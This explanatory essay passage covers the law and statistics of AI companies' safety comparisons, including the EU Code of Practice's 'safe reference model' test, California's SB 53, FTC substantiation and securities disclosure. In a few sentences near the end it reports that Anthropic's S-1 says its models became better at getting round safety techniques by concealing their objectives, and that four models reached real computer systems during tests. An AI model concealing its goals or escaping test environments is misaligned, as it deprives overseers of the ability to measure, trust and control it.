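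By the same arithmetic, a clean record is weak evidence that an AI catastrophe is unlikely. No AI model has killed thousands of people in the four years since OpenAI launched ChatGPT. If the risk were the same each year, four clean years would rule out only an annual risk above 53%, with 95% confidence. Ruling out an annual risk above 1% would take about 300 clean years. The result would also hold only if models stayed the same, and they are becoming more capable.

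A clean record is even less useful for comparing two companies. Suppose one company's models have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and another's have a 1% chance. The second company's models are ten times as dangerous, but there is a 96% chance that both companies will go four years without a catastrophe and so have identical records.

Car researchers count less severe events because there are too few deaths to compare. Waymo's totals imply that its cars had about three crashes with a serious or fatal injury, where human drivers would have had about 58. Even allowing for chance in such a small number, that is a reduction of at least 85%. It is also good evidence about deaths, because much the same collisions cause serious injuries and deaths. AI developers can likewise count break-ins and attempts to get round restrictions. But nobody has seen such an incident lead to a catastrophe,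 so nobody knows how many fewer catastrophes to expect if a company halves its incidents.

### Britain's fixed standard

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets safety goals for self-driving cars without comparing them with rivals' cars. The government must write safety principles that aim for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The phrase comes from the law on careless driving, which compares a motorist's driving with that of a competent and careful driver. The principles must also aim to make British roads safer overall than they would be without the cars, so the Act combines a fixed standard with something like the FDA's population test.

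A careful driver is a harder standard to meet than an average driver. Suppose careful drivers drive 90% of all miles and have one injury crash per million miles, while drunk, tired and distracted drivers drive the other 10% and have ten per million. The average is then 1.9 per million. The maker of a self-driving car that has 1.5 per million could truthfully claim 21% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but the car would have 50% more than careful drivers. Streetsblog USA made a similar complaint about the comparison in IIHS's study, calling the human driver a "way too low" bar.

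The higher standard is also harder to measure. Waymo has compared its software in simulations with a model of a sober driver whose eyes are on the hazard, but it says it can't calculate a real crash rate for such drivers because nobody records how far they drive. British regulators will lack the same data.

The Act deals with marketing separately. Ministers can reserve certain words or symbols for vehicles the government has authorised as self-driving, and a business commits a crime if it uses them for any other vehicle. A second offence covers promotions likely to confuse people about whether an unauthorised vehicle can safely drive itself. A company responsible for authorised vehicles also commits a crime if it gives the authorities false safety information or withholds information they require. None of this would stop the maker of an authorised car from calling it safer than a competitor's.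 The marketing rules address a greater danger, that a driver will stop watching the road because of a product's name.

Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, but most of it depends on detailed regulations. In June 2025 the government began consulting on which terms to protect and said it aimed to bring the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027. It planned to allow small pilots of driverless taxis and buses from spring 2026, before the full authorisation system was ready.

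## The law that now applies to AI companies' safety comparisons

Neither the European Union nor the United States requires an AI company to get approval before calling its model safer than a rival's, although American law requires approval for such claims about tobacco. The EU has a detailed test for deciding when one model is as safe as another, but the test is meant to spare developers repeated work and does not cover advertising. California can fine a large developer that misleads people about catastrophic risk. Most other comparisons fall under older laws on advertising and selling shares.

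### The EU's test for a "similarly safe or safer" model

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale dangers that come with advanced abilities. Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice that independent experts wrote and the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. The Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

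The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, requires every signatory to assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A signatory may release a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. It can skip some of the work if the new model is no more dangerous than an earlier one, called a "safe reference model". The signatory compares the models one risk at a time, so a new model can pass for biological weapons but fail for cyberattacks.

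| | What the company must show |
|---|---|
| The reference model's history | It went on the market before 10 July 2025, or its developer completed a full risk assessment, found the risks acceptable and sent a report to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator |
| Visibility | The company knows enough about the reference model's design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards |
| No warning signs | Nothing else gives reasonable grounds to think the reference model's risks unacceptable |
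| Scenarios | The company foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm |
| Capabilities | The new model scores no higher on any relevant benchmark, apart from a negligible margin of error |
| Other differences | The company knows of no difference in design, tendencies or safeguards that could materially increase the risk, and has no other reason to think it has increased |

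The condition on scenarios can cover a danger that test scores miss. Suppose a new model gets the same scores as the old one on biology tests but can also order laboratory supplies by itself. An attacker could use it in a new way, so the company could not rely on the comparison.

Because of the condition on capabilities, "safer" here largely means "no more capable". Companies may disregard minor gains in ability that do not materially increase the risk, but a new flagship model will usually score well above its predecessor and so fail the test, even if it behaves better. A smaller, cheaper version of an existing model is more likely to pass.

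Companies must also leave a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement errors and for gaps in what they know about the reference model. The Code gives no figure for this margin. Suppose the reference model answers 60% of 400 dangerous biology questions correctly and the new one answers 57%. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 10 points lower to about 4 points higher, so the new model could still be more capable. With 4,000 questions and the same scores, the interval would run from about 5 points lower to 1 point lower, and the company could be much more confident that the new model is less capable.

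A reference model can lose its status, for instance if an incident reveals that its risks were never acceptable. The company then has six months to find another reference or do all the work it skipped on the newer model. It might retire the newer model before the deadline.

The Code is unclear about whether a model that passed the test can serve as the reference for the next one. If it can, the Code allows risk creep.

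### Which duties the status lifts

A company that passes the test can drop four duties:

| Duty | Condition for dropping it |
|---|---|
| Have independent outside experts test the model before release | The model passes for the risk they would test |
| Give outside evaluators free access after release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards | The model passes for the risk they would study |
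| Update the risk report every six months, if the model is among the company's most capable | The model passes for every risk the company identified |
| Publish a summary of the risk report | The model has the status of "similarly safe or safer" |

A company whose models all have the status also does not have to publish a summary of its safety framework. It must still report serious incidents and keep its safeguards in place, and it must explain to the AI Office how both models meet the conditions.

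The exemptions save work that might add little, since a weaker copy of a well-studied model probably won't behave in many unexpected ways. But they also exclude the outsiders most likely to notice a mistake in the comparison. The company would show its reasoning to the AI Office but might not publish any of it.

A company can rarely use a rival's closed model as the reference. Under the Code, a company is presumed to have enough visibility into its own models, but into another developer's model only if it has everything it would need for a full risk assessment, including the weights. OpenAI, for example, does not give its weights to Anthropic. A company could argue that it knows enough about a rival's model by other means, but it would need a wider safety margin to allow for what it could not see. Competitor clauses in companies' own frameworks set no comparable standard for how much a company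 must know about its rival.

### A looser rule for security

Commitment 6 of the Code, which covers protection against theft, sets a much looser standard for comparing models. A model is exempt if its capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" whose weights anyone can download. The reasoning is that thieves gain little by stealing a model worse than one they can download for free.

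The exemption sets no conditions on the open model's safety. The model's developer need not have assessed it or found its risks acceptable, and the company claiming the exemption need not know how it works. So if Meta published a very capable open model, signatories could stop applying the Code's security measures to any weaker models they have. Samwald and colleagues require the closed model to be inferior to the open one, not just equal to it, but they don't say how to rank a model that is worse at biology and better at hacking. A company that read "inferior" as "inferior on average" could leave a dangerous hacking model poorly guarded.

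### California's ban on misleading statements

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It forbids frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks.

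The Act defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The model must have contributed in one of a few ways, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Elon Musk's remark that nobody had killed themselves because of Grok would fall outside the ban because it concerned individual deaths. The ban would apply to a company's claim that its safeguards against biological weapons were stronger than any rival's, because that is a statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk.

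A company has a defence if its statement was both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. Reasonableness could be hard to judge. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic rated a risk as "very low" without knowing that its biological-weapons filters were off for contractors. Nothing suggests bad faith, but whether the rating was reasonable would depend on how often a careful developer checks that its filters are running, and no industry standard specifies this.

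Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for them. That maximum is less than a millionth of Anthropic's value on its first day of trading. A company found to have misled the public about a catastrophe would probably lose far more money from customers leaving than from the penalty.

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made an early allegation under the Act. It accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act independently over long periods, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The attorney general does not appear to have brought a case over this or any other statement. The dispute shows how a company can benefit from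 a vague promise both when it advertises the promise and when it is accused of breaking it.

The federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI. A budget bill included a moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 binds developers unless a court blocks it or Congress overrides it.

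New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, has a similar ban. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 banned only knowingly false statements by large developers in or about their safety documents, so it would have allowed careless ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December after agreeing on changes that brought it closer to California's law. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

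### What an advertiser must be able to prove

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) requires advertisers to have evidence for a factual claim before they make it, a rule known as substantiation. A company that first compares its product with rivals' after receiving a complaint has already broken the rule, even if the results support the claim. If the advertisement mentions tests, the company must have tests that show what the company says they show. For other claims, the evidence required depends partly on how much harm a false claim could do, so a claim about safety needs more support than one about speed.

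The FTC has applied this to a comparison between AI products. In December 2024 it accused IntelliVision, which sells facial-recognition software, of claiming without adequate evidence that its product had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market and no racial or gender bias. According to the complaint, IntelliVision's software was not among the 100 best in tests by a government laboratory. The company settled by agreeing not to make such claims without reliable testing.

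In October 2026 the commission also sent a civil investigative demand, a compulsory request for information, to Anthropic, a frontier developer, according to *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026). The demand covers consumer protection, privacy, and product safety and security. Such a demand is not an accusation. Eight state attorneys general have gone further and are suing OpenAI.

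Competitors, but not customers, can sue under the Lanham Act, a federal law that covers false statements in commercial advertising about the advertiser's own products or a rival's. The competitor has to prove that the statement is false or misleading, that it would influence buyers, and that it has caused or is likely to cause commercial harm. Showing that the advertiser had no evidence is not normally enough. But if the advertisement says that tests prove the claim, the competitor can win by showing that the tests do not prove it. For example, if Anthropic advertised that tests proved its model safer than ChatGPT, OpenAI could challenge the claim by showing that Anthropic had tested an outdated version of ChatGPT.

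None of this applies to "puffery", a boast so vague that no reasonable buyer would rely on it as a fact. But context can turn such a boast into a factual claim. In *Pizza Hut v. Papa John's* (2000), an appeals court held that "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was puffery by itself but became misleading once Papa John's used it beside advertisements comparing the two chains' sauce and dough. Pizza Hut still lost because it had not shown that the slogan affected what people bought.

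The EU has specific rules for advertisements that identify a competitor, even by implication. Under a 2006 directive, the comparison must be objective and must concern features that are relevant, representative and verifiable. It must not be misleading or denigrate the rival. Courts and regulators can order the advertiser to produce its evidence. In a 2006 case about supermarket prices, *Lidl Belgium v. Colruyt*, the EU's highest court held that an advertiser need not print every detail of a comparison but must tell people where and how they can check it.

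### Three phrases under these rules

"The safest AI" might pass as puffery on a billboard with nothing else on it. That defence would weaken if the company printed the phrase above a chart of test results or used it to sell a children's chatbot, since parents may well take it as fact. The company would then need evidence that its AI is safer than every serious competitor's, and one safer rival would make the claim false. It would also have to decide what "safest" covers, because a company with the lowest rate of one harm and the highest rate of another would struggle to defend the word.

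Anthropic's statement that Mythos 5 "shows more aligned behavior than models from other developers" is closer to a factual claim, because testers can measure behaviour and Anthropic cited measurements. A competitor could object that an average over 173 simulated scenarios does not support such a general claim. But Anthropic published the statement in a system card, which a court might treat as research rather than advertising. In *ONY v. Cornerstone Therapeutics* (2013), an appeals court refused to let a drug company sue over conclusions in a scientific article, because the article described its data and methods accurately and scientists still disagreed about the subject. Anthropic would have less protection if its sales staff repeated the statement to customers without saying which scenarios, judges and models the tests used. In Europe, it would also have to make the comparison checkable.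 Anyone can download the testing program, but a customer would also need the scenarios and the rivals' scores.

"We take safety seriously" is almost always puffery, because it makes no comparison and nobody can measure it. It can still mislead if the company adds a specific promise, such as that experts test every model before release, and then skips the tests. Lawyers therefore have good reason to prefer the vague sentence, which gives customers no information for comparing companies.

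### What Anthropic told investors

Securities law covers what a company says to people who buy its shares. Anthropic filed its prospectus publicly on 26 October 2026, and its shares began trading on 19 November, according to *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (McQue, 2026). Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors who lose money can sue over a material falsehood or misleading omission in a prospectus without proving that the company intended to deceive them.

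The cover page of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) mentions a commitment to AI "safety and responsibility" but does not rank the company against its rivals. It supports the commitment by describing who controls the company. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance shareholders' profits against a public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can generally elect most of the directors. The founders hold a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters.

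Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust looks more like a good governance body than an AI safety body. If so, someone who considers Anthropic safer than its rivals because of the trust is giving the trust too much credit.

*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in its S-1 filing that its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. The company warned that its ability to measure how aligned the models are "may decline as a result". That is a reason to give less weight to any safety ranking based on measurements of alignment, including Anthropic's own.

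In the filing, Anthropic also treats safety as a commercial cost. It disclosed that it had delayed training its next base model for more than a month while it improved protection against theft. According to Almazora, it warned that similar pauses could delay revenue and let competitors pull ahead. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, quotes a further warning that the company's stance on safety could bring "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic wanted to sound as normal as possible, and so played down both the danger and its willingness to make sacrifices for safety. Anthropic says more about the benefits of caution when it addresses customers and recruits.

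Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO* reported that Mark Levine, the New York City comptroller, urged Anthropic to pause its share sale until it had resolved concerns about its governance, safety and pace of development. Levine's office manages investments for the city's pension funds. He could decline to buy the shares but could not stop the sale, and Anthropic went ahead with it the following month.

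### How courts treat safety statements to investors

American courts usually dismiss lawsuits over general statements such as "safety is our priority", for much the same reason that they tolerate puffery in advertisements. They take specific statements more seriously. Massey Energy, a coal company, told investors that its injury rate was better than the industry average. After an explosion at one of its mines killed 29 people in 2010, shareholders sued, alleging that the company had understated the rate and misled them about its commitment to safety. A federal judge let the case proceed in 2012, and it later settled for $265 million.

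Boeing made an even broader comparison after a 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018. In a press release, it called the aircraft "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". The Securities and Exchange Commission found that an internal review had already identified a flight-control system as a safety issue, and that Boeing had begun redesigning it. A second 737 MAX crashed in March 2019. Boeing paid $200 million in 2022 to settle the Commission's charges, without admitting or denying them. The claim might have passed for a boast in other circumstances, but Boeing made it to reassure people about a particular danger while it had evidence to the contrary.

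Presenting a comparison as an opinion gives a company only partial protection. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a registration statement can still mislead if the company omits facts about the basis for the opinion that a reasonable investor would expect to hear. Suppose an AI company writes "we believe our models are safer than our competitors'" but has compared them only with competitors' models from the year before. The belief may be genuine, but an investor would assume the company had looked at current rivals.

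Warnings help a company's defence only if they are candid about what has already happened. An appeals court ruled against Facebook on this point in 2023 because the company had described misuse of users' data as a possibility when it allegedly knew the misuse had already occurred. Anthropic avoided that mistake by disclosing its models' break-ins. According to Almazora, the prospectus says that four models reached real computer systems during tests, in sessions lasting between 10 and 34 hours. A shareholder would find it hard to argue later that Anthropic had hidden the problem.

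These laws therefore reward companies for disclosing risks to investors, but do little to make anyone compare those risks with a rival's. OpenAI has no prospectus to compare with Anthropic's, so an investor comparing the two companies' safety could read roughly 94 pages of risk factors from Anthropic but nothing equivalent from OpenAI.

### The auditors due by 31 December

The White House accord of September 2026 could eventually supply some independent evidence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, will hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The companies set January dates for control standards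 and board reviews, so they will choose their auditors before the control standards are due.

In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) sees a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who will audit the auditors. The question is fair, although Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from a rule requiring accreditation. Accountants who audit public companies answer to a regulator that inspects their work, but the accord's auditors will answer mainly to the companies that pay them unless the White House gives the agreement legal force. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering doing so.

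Nothing announced so far would require the auditors to check comparisons between companies. An audit of internal controls tests whether a company does what it says it does. Anthropic's auditor might confirm that Anthropic's filters are running and that its incident counts match its records, but it would have no right to inspect OpenAI's filters or records. It would have to rely on public documents for OpenAI's side of any comparison.

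The companies could fix this without new legislation. Two of them could hire the same auditor, give it equal access to their current models and ask it to run the same tests on both. Short of that, a company could ask its auditor to review each comparative claim before publishing it and state which rival models, dates and settings the evidence covers. Auditors already do similar work when they check individual figures in companies' environmental reports. A developer that advertises its model as safer and declines such a review would have to explain why.
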